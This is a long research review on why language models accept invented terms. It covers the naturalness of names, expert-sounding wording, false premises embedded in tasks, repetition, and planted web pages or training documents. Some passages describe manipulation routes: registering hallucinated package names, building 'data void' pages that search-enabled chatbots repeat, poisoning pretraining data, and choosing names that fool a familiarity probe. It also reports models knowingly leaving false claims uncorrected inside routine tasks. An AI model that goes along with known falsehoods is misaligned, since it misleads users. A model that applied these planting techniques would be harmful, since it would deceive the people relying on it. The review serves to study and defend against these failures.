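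The true effect of naturalness could be larger than measured. Jung and Gonen built all their inventions to look plausible, so the collection contains few terms as clumsy as "stofwus". Comparing fairly natural terms with each other can miss a large difference between natural and clumsy ones. A count out of 28 is also a noisy measure of how misleading a term is, and noise weakens correlations.

Naturalness may not be the cause, because the researchers did not vary one feature while keeping the others fixed. The six models that Jung and Gonen tested on the full collection explained an average of 42% of the invented festivals when asked what they were about, but 25% of the invented elections. If the festivals also have more predictable names, some of the correlation with log-probability comes from the subject. The features also overlap, since a term that stays close to a real one will often be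 more predictable.

The correlation with similarity may come partly from replies that describe a real thing with a similar name, which the benchmark counts as hallucinations. Jung and Gonen found 3,656 hallucinations that never repeated the invented term exactly. Half used a close variant instead, including 327 whose variant appears in the Dolma collection. Counting those 327 as abstentions would lower the overall hallucination rate by only 0.45 percentage points. But Jung and Gonen could not reliably count replies that switched to a less similar real term, so substitution may still explain part of the correlation.

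The results of Bang and colleagues fit the fluency hypothesis less well. The models they tested accepted recombined names more often than names made up by language models. If fluency alone mattered, the opposite should happen, because names written by a model should be fairly predictable to other models. Bang and colleagues noticed that models often recognise that names they generated themselves do not exist, so they had two models propose names and a third combine them. The resulting names still fooled models less often than the recombined names did. The two sets cover different subjects, so this does not refute the hypothesis, but it suggests that predictability is not the main influence.

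### Letter patterns that people notice and models miss

*Pseudowords as probes* provides the strongest evidence against assuming that findings about people simply carry over to models. The study tested whether models connect the form of a made-up word with a meaning as people do. In its two experiments, Italian speakers chose the option closer in meaning to a given word.

In the first experiment, 60 people saw a real word and two pseudowords in each of 50 trials. For example, they decided whether "enfi" or "mavinchi" was closer to "alcolismo" (alcoholism). In the second, another 60 people saw one pseudoword, such as "troganerio", and two real words, such as "plotone" (platoon) and "assessore" (councillor). FastText had rated one option in each trial as related to the given word and the other as unrelated. It represents a word by the overlapping groups of letters in it, so it can estimate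 a meaning even for a word absent from its training data.

The researchers gave the same trials to five language models and calculated how often each model's choice matched that of an individual participant. Guessing would match 50% of the time. Each model completed the trials three times with a plain instruction and three times with an instruction to respond as a native Italian speaker. For each instruction, the researchers used the model's most frequent answer.

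| Agreement with individual people | Two pseudowords to choose from | Two real words to choose from |
|---|---|---|
| FastText | 66.3% | 58.1% |
| GPT-4o | 50.2–53.8% | 56.4–59.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 52.2–54.3% | 55.5–58.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48.5–52.8% | 55.5–58.3% |
| o4-mini | 54.2–56.1% | 57.8–58.5% |
| Minerva 7B | 54.8–58.8% | 44.3–50.7% |

These percentages look low partly because people disagreed with one another. The average trial was about as divided as a 71-to-29 vote, so a model that always picked the majority answer would have matched individuals only about 70% of the time. FastText came close to that limit when both options were pseudowords. Among the language models, only Minerva, trained with Italian as a main language, did reliably better than chance in that experiment, and only with the plain instruction. GPT-4o's answers looked much like guesses. With the plain instruction,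 it gave the same answer in all three runs for 32% of the items, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing.

The models did better when both options were real words. But the letter-based similarity that fastText measures predicted agreement with people for only one model, DeepSeek-R1. The paper suggests two reasons: tokenization may hide the useful letter groups, and models trained mostly on English may learn little about the sounds of Italian. Minerva's result fits the second reason, but it is weak evidence because it comes from one model with a narrow lead.

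The study also compared effort, which is close to what psychologists mean by fluency. It tested whether DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, which reason before they answer, produced longer reasoning on trials that took people longer, and found no consistent relationship. A model therefore does not necessarily use more computation on a word that people find hard to process.

These results do not contradict PhantomBench, because the models had to judge what a word might mean and never had to say whether they knew it. A model could be bad at guessing that "enfi" suggests alcoholism and still treat well-formed words as more familiar. The experiments also included no clumsy words for comparison, but they show that how natural a word sounds to a human reader is a poor guide to how a model will treat it.

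Models do pick up some meaning from the form of a word. *Iconicity in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that both people and language models could guess the meanings of words that a model had invented to sound like what they meant. These words probably contain stronger hints than Wuggy's pseudowords, which may explain the different result.

### How much does spelling alone reveal?

If invented names look slightly odd, a detector could learn to spot the oddness without measuring whether the model knows the name. Brzezinka checked for this in the larger study of Polish names. A classifier that used only short sequences of letters separated the real names from the invented ones with an AUROC of 0.786. Length and token counts reached at most 0.61.

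The probe reached 0.934 in Bielik, 0.903 in PLLuM, 0.871 in Gemma 4 and 0.859 in Qwen3, so it uses information that this spelling classifier does not. But the classifier, using spelling alone, achieved between two thirds and four fifths of the probe's improvement over guessing, so the two could be using much of the same information. Brzezinka matched the names by token count but not by letter patterns or how common their parts are, and acknowledges that the probe may partly detect how natural a name looks.

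The probe seems less likely to have used this shortcut in Bielik and PLLuM, because its score also rose with popularity, which is hard to judge from spelling. In Gemma 4 and Qwen3, the score hardly rose with popularity, so the probe may have relied more on how the names looked.

An attacker could raise a signal that partly reflects spelling by choosing a name with more typical letters. A signal that mostly reflects exposure in training would be hard to fake this way. Brzezinka suggests testing the probe on real people and places that appeared only after a model's training data ended. Their names are as natural as any others, but the model cannot know them, so if the probe rated them as familiar, it would be responding to the form of the name.

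### New words, new combinations and near-copies

"Natural-sounding" covers several kinds of invention, and the evidence differs for each.

#### New single words

Invented single words seem to fool models less often than invented phrases. PhantomBench includes 302 medical inventions based on a list of drugs, diseases and symptoms, such as "Clutterine" and "Convulorrhea". It also has 28,347 inventions based on longer medical terms, such as "levamisole dermatitis". All six models explained the first kind less often than the second.

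| Share explained when asked for the meaning | Inventions such as "Clutterine" | Inventions such as "levamisole dermatitis" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% | 25% |
| Mistral 7B | 24% | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5% | 13% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 6% | 11% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 17% | 30% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73% | 87% |

The two sets come from different sources, so the number of words may not be the reason for the gap. A likely explanation is that a phrase gives the model many more clues to a meaning than a word like "clutterine" does. Levamisole is a real drug and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin, so a model can put together a definition even if the phrase never appeared in its training data.

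A single word can still contain a useful hint. Many drug names, for example, end in letters that show the type of drug, such as "-olol" for beta blockers, a group of heart medicines. *What's in a Name?* (2026) tests whether models use such hints as shortcuts with fictitious drugs. In one task, a model had to choose among a definition that matched the parts of the name, two other definitions, and the answer that the drug does not exist.

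The researchers also examined 70 replies that treated fictitious drugs as real. In 79% of them, at least some of the information belonged to a real drug, often because the model took the invented name as a synonym for that drug. Since the sample included only replies that had accepted the name, it can't show how often models do so. But the replies suggest that a made-up word can mislead a model by resembling a particular known word, even if how natural it sounds overall has little effect.

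#### New combinations of real words

The most striking results for combinations involve software packages. Programmers often install packages of ready-made code by name from public registries. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) asked 17 open models to use packages that do not exist. Sixteen of the models wrote code for one called "dotenv-vault-lite", a plausible extension of the real package dotenv. The largest model, DeepSeek-V3.2, also supplied an installation command, a list of options and a security tip. If an attacker registered that name, a programmer who followed the instructions would install the attacker's code.

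Across all models, 94% of requests for invented packages from npm, the main JavaScript registry, led to made-up code, compared with 87% for Rust packages, 63% for Python modules and 33% for Java libraries. Naming conventions may contribute to these differences. JavaScript packages often have short names made of ordinary words, so a new combination can look normal. But programmers also use the registries differently, and Dasu and colleagues did not vary the names while keeping everything else the same.

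Differences between requests accounted for 34% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 15% for differences between models, so some requests are much more misleading than others. The small correlations in PhantomBench suggest that predictable wording explains only a small part of the difference between requests, although the two benchmarks contain very different inventions.

#### Near-copies of real names

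Misspelled versions of real package names fooled the same models much less often, with only 14% of replies containing made-up code. At first sight, this supports the fluency hypothesis, because natural-sounding inventions fooled the models about seven times as often as misspelled names.

However, the comparison is unfair because a misspelled name has an obvious correct version and "dotenv-vault-lite" does not. Dasu and colleagues counted a reply as correct if it used the real package, which a model could do without noticing that the misspelled package does not exist. The low rate may therefore show that models are good at correcting typos, not that clumsy names make them more cautious.

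Ferrando and colleagues' examples suggest that some models also detect near-copies internally, since "Michael Joordan" activated the feature for unknown names in Gemma 2. In PhantomBench, however, inventions closer to a real term were more misleading (a correlation of 0.21). These results may be compatible, because changing a letter in a famous name can break it into unusual tokens, while replacing one word in a technical phrase leaves the other words intact. If so, an attacker would do better to keep whole words from a real term than to alter its spelling.

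### Has anyone changed only the naturalness?

*What's in a Name?* comes close to answering this question, because it focuses on how the parts of a made-up word lead a model to a definition. But a meaningful ending makes a word both more natural and easier to define, so a test of drug endings cannot separate the effect of fluency from that of meaning. Galeone and colleagues' model declined fewer questions about plausible inventions than about obvious ones, but those questions also differed in subject and form.

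PhantomBench, Brzezinka's study of names and the software benchmark do not separate these influences either. Researchers could use Wuggy and letter-sequence models to make several versions of an invented word, from smooth to clumsy, with the same number of tokens and the same distance from any real word. If a model explained the smooth versions more often when asked the same question, the difference would be unlikely to come from resemblance to real words or from meaningful parts.

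## Does confident, expert-sounding wording make a model accept an invented term?

The text around an invented term can make a model more likely to accept it, but a confident, expert tone may not be the main reason. The largest measured effect comes from putting a false claim inside a routine request, such as one for a summary. Models often fail to correct the claim there, even when they correct it if it appears alone. Most of the experiments used false claims about real things, so they are only indirect evidence about invented terms.

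### The Moses illusion

People also overlook false details in questions. In 1981, Erickson and Mattson asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Most people answer "two", although they know the story is about Noah. In the first experiment, participants missed the false detail in such questions about 52% of the time, though a check showed that they knew the correct version.

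In a second experiment, people judged statements true or false instead of answering questions. They missed the false detail about 27% of the time, perhaps because their task was now to check the statements. But Erickson and Mattson had also switched from a computer screen, which showed each sentence for five seconds, to a printed booklet, so people may have had more time to notice the error.

A common explanation is that people accept a question if it roughly matches what they remember. According to Lynne Reder's laboratory page at Carnegie Mellon University, the rest of the question brings the expected story so strongly to mind that the reader misses the mismatch. People make the same mistake when asked what Louis Armstrong said as he first set foot on the moon, although they know he was a jazz musician. Reder and two colleagues titled a 1996 paper on the illusion "Response bias not sensitivity".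 In signal-detection terms, this means the error comes from people's threshold for objecting rather than their ability to tell a distorted question from a sound one.

The parallel with invented terms is imperfect. Readers can notice that "Moses" is wrong because it contradicts something they remember. An invented term contradicts nothing, so a model can only detect that it has no information about the term.

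### Made-up details in medical cases

In a 2025 study in *Communications Medicine*, Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested six language models on 300 physician-designed patient cases, each containing one made-up detail. HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info* gives two examples, a laboratory test named "serum neurostatin" and a symptom named "cardiac spiral sign".

The researchers counted a reply as a hallucination if it endorsed the made-up detail, elaborated on it or treated it as valid. A reply that never mentioned the detail did not count, even though it gave the reader no warning. The average rate was 66%, according to Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025). GPT-4o had the lowest rate, at 53%, and a distilled version of DeepSeek had the highest, at more than 80%.

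The researchers then added one line to the prompt as a reminder that the information might be inaccurate, according to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*. The average rate fell to 44%, and GPT-4o's to 23%. Lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token, made no real difference. This makes sense if the most probable reply already explained the made-up detail, because a lower temperature makes the most probable tokens even more likely.

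These results show that models often accept invented terms in clinical text, but not whether the clinical style is the reason, because the reported comparisons changed the warning and the temperature without changing the style.

### Does a warning help a model detect the problem?

A warning could help a model tell made-up details from real ones, or it could make the model doubt everything. All of Omar and colleagues' cases contained a made-up detail, so their results cannot distinguish between these effects.

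*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) includes both sound questions and questions with false premises. With a standard prompt, a Llama model never explicitly disputed a false premise. When told to challenge premises, it disputed 74% of the false ones but also objected to 57% of the sound questions. For example, it objected that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is not an antibiotic. Qwen2.5-7B did worse, disputing 76% of the false premises and 78% of the sound questions.

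Counting a disputed false premise as a hit and a disputed sound question as a false alarm gives a d′ of about 0.47 for Llama and −0.07 for Qwen. The instruction made both models object far more often, but they remained poor at telling false premises from sound questions. Their corrections were also often wrong or missing. An automated check found that Llama correctly objected to only 47% of the false premises and Qwen to 61%. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports that checking presuppositions poorly makes models worse at answering questions in general.

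*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) audits a language model that runs on the user's own device and reports the opposite pattern. The model made up answers to 69.1% of 110 questions with false premises, such as questions about a property of something that does not exist. The reported gaps imply rates of about 26% for a comparable Gemma model, 13% for a Llama model and 7% for a Ministral model. The on-device model refused to answer only 0.7% of 150 questions that did have answers.

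If a refusal or correction counts as an objection, the figures give a d′ of about 2 and a criterion of about +1.5. The model therefore seems to separate the two kinds of question fairly well, but the positive criterion suggests a strong bias towards answering rather than objecting. The paper instead describes the result as a failure to recognise questions that the model should not answer. The d′ and criterion are rough estimates because they rest on a single refusal in the second group, and the answerable questions may have been easy. If they are right, a warning could help this model more than it helped Llama and Qwen.

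### Nonsense in professional jargon

BullshitBench, by Peter Gostev of the model-ranking company Arena, tests models with questions that sound professional but make no sense. One example in The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* (2026) is how switching from tabs to spaces in a company's code will affect customer retention. The test's second version has 100 questions about software, finance, law, medicine and physics, and uses 13 ways of producing nonsense. Kew's *Can your AI model smell bullsh1t?* lists a few of them, including the "plausible nonexistent framework", which is the closest to an invented term.

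Three language models classify each reply by whether it clearly rejects the question, partly challenges it or accepts it. Arena published these scores in early 2026, so newer models may do better.

| Model | Nonsense questions clearly rejected |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 78% |
| Grok 4.20, multi-agent version | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% |
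| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13% |
| GPT-4o | 12% |

Models vary widely in how many questions they reject, and neither size nor reasoning explains the differences well. DeepSeek V3.2 is larger than Qwen 3.5 but rejected far fewer questions. Arena reports that longer reasoning often lowers the score, possibly because developers train reasoning models to solve whatever problem they receive.

Part of that decline may come from the scoring. An independent blog analysis, Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, made 25 comparisons, each between two versions of the same model with different amounts of reasoning. More reasoning raised the score in 8 comparisons and lowered it in 11. Outside Anthropic's Claude family, more reasoning tended to make replies longer, and the judges gave low scores to replies in which the answer outweighed the objection.

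The same analysis found that about 6% of the replies in the "accepted nonsense" category explicitly pointed out a problem. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash noted that "Fiduciary Intensity" is not a standard legal term, then defined it anyway and built a scoring system around it. All three judges gave this reply the lowest score. This score is reasonable if the aim is to protect the user, who still receives a made-up method. But a low score does not prove that a model failed to notice the nonsense.

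BullshitBench also contains only nonsense questions, so a model that rejected everything would score 100%. It does not repeat each question in plain language either. It therefore cannot show whether jargon makes nonsense more convincing, although its results show that many models answer nonsense written in jargon.

### One invented term, four explanations

There are at least four reasons why a model might accept an invented term because of the surrounding text.

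- The wording takes the term's existence for granted, and the model goes along with it.
- The context makes the term more predictable, and the model treats predictable text as familiar.
- The user sounds confident or expert, and the model defers to them.
- The request calls for an explanation or a document, and an objection would not fit.

The term "serum neurostatin" can appear in three kinds of prompt. The bare question is "Is serum neurostatin a real blood test?" The presupposing question is "Why does serum neurostatin rise after a stroke?" The expert paragraph is "As a consultant neurologist, I am reviewing a patient with a stroke. Sodium, potassium and troponin were normal, but serum neurostatin was 48 ng/ml. Write a two-sentence interpretation for the discharge letter."

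The table shows how often each explanation predicts that a model will accept the term. The last column gives a change to the expert paragraph that should reduce acceptance if that explanation is correct.

| Explanation | Bare question | Presupposing question | Expert paragraph | Change to the paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence taken for granted | Rarely | Often | Often | Write that the report lists a value under the label "serum neurostatin" |
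| Predictable term | Rarely | Rarely | Often | Put the neurostatin result before everything else |
| Deference to the user | Rarely | Sometimes | Often | Replace the consultant with a first-year student |
| Demands of the task | Rarely | Sometimes | Often | Ask for a list of anything that needs checking |

All four explanations predict more acceptance in the expert paragraph than in the bare question, so comparing only those two prompts cannot distinguish between them. Adding the presupposing question helps a little. A language model reads from left to right, so only the text before a term can raise its log-probability. In the presupposing question, "stroke" comes after the invented term and cannot have this effect, but the expert paragraph gives three test results before the term, and these could.

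Suppose the term has four tokens, "serum", "neuro", "stat" and "in", with probabilities of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.3 in the bare question. The average log-probability is −3.9. If the list of test results raises the first probability to 0.05 and the second to 0.02, the average rises to −2.8. Most of the increase comes from "serum", which is a real word. An experiment should therefore also measure the invented word separately, because context can make the whole phrase more predictable while the invented word remains almost as surprising as before.

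### The same claim, alone and inside a task

The best evidence on the fourth explanation comes from Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*. They tested eight models on 300 false premises, first alone and then inside a routine task. One task was to summarize Einstein's Nobel Prize acceptance speech for the theory of relativity, although he did not win the prize for relativity.

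The added context included a background (such as a graduate student writing a thesis), a description of the output, and an instruction that discouraged unrequested comments. A language model classified each reply as correcting the error or going along with it.

| Model | Premises corrected when alone | Premises corrected inside a task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96% | 10% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80% | 14% |
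| DeepSeek V3.2 | 94% | 15% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 92% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 51% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% | 68% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 99% | 80% |

Lack of knowledge cannot explain the drop, because these models corrected most of the same errors when the errors appeared alone. Presupposition is also an unlikely explanation, since the false premise was the same in both conditions. The comparison is therefore much more informative than a single rate for questions with false premises.

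The rates may exaggerate the effect of any one request. Chen and colleagues used up to ten versions of the context for each premise and report that it typically took one to four attempts to make a model comply, which suggests that one success was enough to count. The context also discouraged the model from adding comments, so some models may have been following an instruction to leave the error alone. A simple instruction to check facts helped only a little. On 134 premises that Qwen3.5-9B had left uncorrected inside a task, it raised the correction rate from 0% to 20.5%, and it did not help Llama 3.1 8B.

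Chen and colleagues also examined Qwen3.5-9B's activations for those 134 premises. The model represented the false claim almost identically whether the claim stood alone or was inside a task. In the early layers, however, attention to the claim was only about 0.6 times as high when it was inside a task as when it stood alone. By the middle layers, the activations that led to corrections had separated from those that led to compliance. In later layers, attention to the claim was more than twice as high inside a task, but compliance seemed to be already determined by then.

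They conclude that the model registers the error but does not correct it. The model's correct answers in isolation are better evidence for this than its activations. Similar activations show that the model processed the claim in a similar way, but not that it recognised the claim as false in both cases. The lower attention in early layers could also be partly due to the longer prompt, which gives the model more text to attend to.

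### Does the model defer to a confident user?

Chen and colleagues distinguish their result from sycophancy, the tendency to agree with what a user believes, because the pressure came from the task. Their design does not fully separate the two, since the background could include the user's expertise, which might make a model less willing to object.

A more direct test varies how certain the user sounds while keeping the false claim and the question the same. *AdversaRiskQA* (Szelestey, Snelders and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sakib and colleagues did this with open models of fewer than 8 billion parameters. The models accepted false claims more often after "As we know" than after "I think" or "I guess".

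This is consistent with deference, but "as we know" also assumes that the claim is true, while "I think" presents it as an opinion. Comparing "I am certain that" with "I think that" would be a cleaner test, because neither phrase presupposes that the claim is true.

Szelestey and colleagues put "As we know" or similar wording before false claims about health, finance and law, and asked six newer models a question based on each claim. They counted a reply as correct if it would make a reader realise that the claim was false. Excluding empty and otherwise meaningless replies, Qwen3 80B was correct 94.7% of the time on average, and GPT-5 also did well in all three fields. A confident opening alone therefore does not often fool strong models. The researchers did not test hedged versions of the claims, so their results cannot show whether confidence has a smaller effect.

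GPT-5 succeeded, while GPT-5.1 corrected 10% of the false claims inside Chen and colleagues' tasks. The models and false claims differ, but the results suggest that the demands of a task can matter more than a confident opening.

Expert style may have its own effect. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* describes a larger study of 20 models, with more than 3.4 million prompts. The false medical claims came from online discussions, simulated cases, and real hospital discharge notes with one false recommendation added. The researchers presented each case with a neutral prompt and with ten kinds of rhetoric. These included circular reasoning and slippery-slope arguments, according to HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren't immune to medical misinformation*.

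Eyal Klang, one of the researchers, concludes that a claim's wording influences these models more than its correctness does. HLTH (2026) reports his view that the models tend to treat confident clinical language as true. The comparison with neutral prompts can isolate the effect of rhetoric, but a logical fallacy is not the same as an expert tone. Comparing discharge notes with online posts provides weaker evidence about tone because the claims differ as well as the style.

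### Presupposition or predictability?

Presupposition triggers are words and constructions that take something for granted. "She realised that the test had failed" presupposes that the test failed, and "the discovery of neurostatin" presupposes that someone discovered it. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025) varies these triggers, the sentence around them and how probable the scenario is. This can help separate the first two explanations, because a researcher can compare different triggers in equally probable scenarios, and the same trigger in more and less probable ones. But a scenario's probability is not the same as a term's log-probability, which depends on the exact words before it.

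The closest evidence on invented terms is still Jung and Gonen's finding that models explain a term far more often than they accept that it exists. The two cases differ in the task as well as the presupposition, so comparing them cannot separate the first explanation from the fourth.

Predictability has the least direct evidence. Chen and colleagues measured how predictable the words of a false claim were to Qwen3.5-9B. The results were closely correlated between the two conditions (0.96), and they interpret this as showing that the words were equally predictable in both. But the correlation would be just as high if the task made every claim more predictable by the same proportion. To test the explanation, researchers would have to compare average predictability in the two conditions, then check whether the terms that became more predictable were also the ones the model stopped questioning.

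## Can repetition or planted documents make an invention seem known?

Planted documents can lead a chatbot to present an invention as real, and a single web page is sometimes enough. Repeating a false claim within a conversation has less consistent effects, with only some models then rating the claim as truer. Neither result proves that the invention has become familiar to the model, because a chatbot with a search tool may only be passing on what it has just read.

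### Illusory truth in people

In 1977, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino first demonstrated the illusory truth effect, in which repetition makes statements seem truer. College students rated the truth of 60 statements in three sessions held two weeks apart. They gave higher ratings to statements repeated across sessions than to those that appeared only once, whether the repeated statements were true or false.

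A meta-analysis by Dechêne and colleagues (2010) combined the experiments that followed and put the effect at about half a standard deviation. If ratings follow a bell-shaped curve, a random repeated statement would get a higher rating than a random new one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if repetition made no difference.

The usual explanation is that people take the ease of rereading a statement, called processing fluency, as a sign of truth, much as students in the false fame experiments took it as a sign of fame. In *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth*, Fazio and colleagues (2015) found that repetition raised truth ratings even for statements that contradicted what people knew. A claim about an invented term contradicts nothing a person remembers, so their knowledge gives them even less protection.

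Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023), in *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, write that the effect is stronger with more repetitions and weaker with a longer gap between the first reading and the rating. They add that reading a statement again does not raise people's rating if they judged whether it was true the first time. The effect appears when they first do something else with the statement, such as rate how interesting it is.

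### The first test on a language model

Griffin and colleagues ran the same experiment on 1,000 people and on a 2022 version of GPT-3. They wrote 100 new statements, such as "The Philippines has a tricameral legislature". Each person rated 32 statements, then rated 16 of them again along with 16 others. The researchers used GPT-3 to simulate another 1,000 participants, each with a different selection of statements.

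A rise in truth ratings would be hard to interpret on its own, because familiar things can seem better in general, for example more likeable or more important. Psychologists call this the mere exposure effect. Griffin and colleagues therefore also asked for ratings of interest, importance and sentiment (how sad or cheerful a statement is). If repetition raised only the truth ratings, that would be an illusory truth effect, whereas a rise in all four would mean it had made the statements more appealing in general rather than specifically more believable.

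They described the change with a straight line:

r′ = r + offset + tilt × (r − 3.5)

Here r is a statement's average rating from participants who had not seen it before, and r′ is its average from those who had. The offset is the change from r to r′ when r is 3.5, the middle of the 1-to-6 scale. The tilt shows whether the change is larger for statements with a high or low r.

| Offset after an earlier rating on a different scale | People | GPT-3 |
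|---|---|---|
| Truth | +0.26 | +0.54 |
| Interest | −0.03 | −0.20 |
| Sentiment | −0.04 | +0.03 |
| Importance | −0.11 | 0.00 |

The offset differed reliably from zero only for truth ratings, and it did so in both people and GPT-3, so both showed an illusory truth effect. The tilt for truth was negative in both (−0.15 for people and −0.18 for GPT-3), so statements with lower initial truth ratings gained more. For GPT-3, the formula gives a predicted gain of 0.81 points for a statement rated 2 and 0.27 points for one rated 5.

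The parallel between people and GPT-3 is less exact than it looks from the numbers. People had to remember the first round, but GPT-3 has no memory from one prompt to the next, so the researchers began the second prompt with a list of the earlier statements and the model's rating of each. When both rounds asked about truth, repetition didn't boost the truth ratings of either people or GPT-3. People may have stuck to their earlier judgments, while GPT-3 could have copied its earlier ratings from the list.

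A few of the statements contain names that are garbled or seem to refer to nothing, although the set was not designed to test invented terms. One is "The Ohio Penguins are a baseball team". Without earlier exposure, people gave it an average truth rating of 3.7, while GPT-3 was more doubtful and gave it 1.6. The published results do not show how repetition affected statements of this kind.

### Newer models disagree with one another

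*Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, September 2026) tested four small models on the same 100 statements. The researchers asked each model to act as a social media user and showed it five news feeds of four posts each. One statement appeared in every feed, and the other 15 posts appeared once each. In the same conversation, the model then rated the repeated statement and three it had not yet seen on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers collected 336,000 ratings of truth, importance, sentiment and interest.

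| Average change for repeated statements | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5 nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | +0.98 | +1.01 | +0.10 | −0.04 |
| Importance | +0.61 | +1.18 | −0.15 | 0.00 |
| Sentiment | +0.70 | +0.38 | −0.32 | −0.08 |
| Interest | +0.08 | +0.53 | −0.11 | −0.26 |

Bouleimen and colleagues conclude that Gemma shows a genuine illusory truth effect, because repetition raised its truth ratings more than any of its other ratings. They attribute Qwen's result to mere exposure, since all its ratings rose and importance rose most. Llama's truth ratings rose slightly while its other ratings fell. GPT-5 nano's truth ratings did not change, and it rated repeated statements as less interesting.

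The contrast between Gemma and Qwen depends partly on which ratings are compared. Qwen's truth ratings rose about twice as much as its interest ratings and more than twice as much as its sentiment ratings. Compared with the average change in the other three ratings, truth ratings rose by an extra 0.51 points in Gemma, 0.31 in Qwen and 0.29 in Llama. The models may therefore differ more in the size of repetition's effect than in the kind of effect. GPT-5 nano is the clear exception, with an extra rise of 0.07 points.

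Bouleimen and colleagues suggest that training decisions explain the differences between models, but their experiment did not vary training. The other posts in the feeds accounted for about 25% of the variation in ratings, while repetition, the type of rating and the choice of model together accounted for only 6%. The temperature setting made no difference.

The design also leaves open whether repetition was the cause, because each statement appeared either five times or not at all, and one appearance might have been enough. A post is some evidence for a claim, though weak, since someone has apparently asserted it, so a model could reasonably raise its rating a little. The researchers had also asked the models to play a social media user, so a model might have been imitating a person who believes what they keep reading.

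Other experiments had similarly mixed results. Bouleimen and colleagues cite Fastowski and Kasneci's finding that GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 resisted repeated false information well, while Llama 2 13B quickly became less accurate. They also cite Geng and colleagues' finding that GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7% after ten rounds of discussion. A discussion adds new arguments as well as repeating old ones, so a model that resists plain repetition could still change its position during a discussion.

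These studies only partly support the prediction that repeating an invention makes a model more likely to treat it as known. They measured whether a model rates a claim as true, and neither asked it to explain an invented term nor allowed it to abstain.

### In the conversation, in a retrieved page or in training

An invention can be repeated in three places, and each would affect a model through a different mechanism.

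When an invented term comes up again in a conversation, the model can copy it from the earlier mention, which is still in its context, so the term becomes much more predictable. Suppose a made-up word has three tokens with probabilities of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 the first time it appears, giving an average log-probability of −4.6. If the probabilities rise to 0.05, 0.9 and 0.95 the second time, the average rises to about −1.1. The word is now far more fluent by this measure, but the model has learned nothing about what it refers to. The effect ends with the conversation because the model's weights have not changed.

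A search tool adds text from a web page to the prompt. This text also makes the term more predictable, but it includes statements about what the term means, so the model can answer without any stored knowledge and can name the page. If the search tool caused an answer, the answer should disappear when the tool is off.

If an invented term appears in enough training documents, the model may predict it easily, activate features for known entities when it reads the name, and recall the false facts. Because training changes the weights, these effects would remain in a new conversation, even without search. Griffin and colleagues considered training GPT-3 on their statements but decided against it, because the result would be more like a fact learned at school than a statement read a few minutes earlier.

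*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) is about this training route. According to the title of one work it cites, poisoning a language model takes "a near-constant number" of planted documents. If so, an attacker would not need to plant more documents when developers train on more text. But poisoning experiments often teach a model to misbehave when a prompt contains a trigger phrase, which is different from making an invented disease or product seem well known.

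### What a single web page can do

The best controlled evidence on retrieved pages comes from *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026). A data void is a search topic on which the web has little or no reliable information. The researchers created 56 data voids, wrote one web page for each, and checked whether chatbots used it. Some were coined terms, such as "algorithmic sanctuary zones", which the page described as places where all sensors and tracking are switched off. Others attached a false claim to a recent event, gave an old term a new meaning, reworded a familiar concept or described a conspiracy.

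Before publishing the pages, the researchers asked ChatGPT about each topic and kept those for which its web search found little or nothing. For reworded concepts, they instead expected it to find information about the original concept. They also put distinctive made-up details on each page, such as a "Prof. Benji Nato", so they could recognise the page's content in a reply.

They hosted the pages at three levels of visibility. The most visible were on a website more than six years old that Google indexed automatically. The next most visible were on new websites that the researchers submitted to Google, and the least visible were on new websites that they left for search engines to find. After 25 days, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about each topic in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone, and got 504 replies.

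| Replies that used, cited or listed the planted page | Gemini | ChatGPT | Sonar Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established website | 78% | 38% | 52% |
| New website, submitted to Google | 14% | 43% | 30% |
| New website, not submitted | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Overall, the planted page turned up in 31% of replies, and 109 replies, or about 22% of the total, passed on the invented content without a warning. Of the other replies in which the page appeared, seven only listed it as a source and 40 included a warning, for example that the claim was unverified.

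A sceptical tone made little difference to how often the planted content appeared, but it made a warning more likely. Among replies containing the planted content, ChatGPT flagged it in 54% when the user sounded sceptical and 21% when the question was neutral. For Gemini, the shares were 29% and 6%. Users who asked an ordinary, neutral question were therefore the least likely to be warned.

Adding two phrases from the planted page to each neutral question also raised the share of replies with planted content, from 29–32% to 38–39%, probably because the extra words helped the search tool find the page. Someone who has picked up an invention's vocabulary from a forum may therefore be more likely to receive the attacker's prepared answer.

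Coined terms did about as well as the average strategy. False claims about recent events did best, with about 3.6 times the average odds of success, and questions that implied a conspiracy did worst, with about 0.3 times the average odds. Guerra and colleagues suggest that loaded questions may trigger a model's safeguards, but they did not test this.

#### Fluent pages had no advantage

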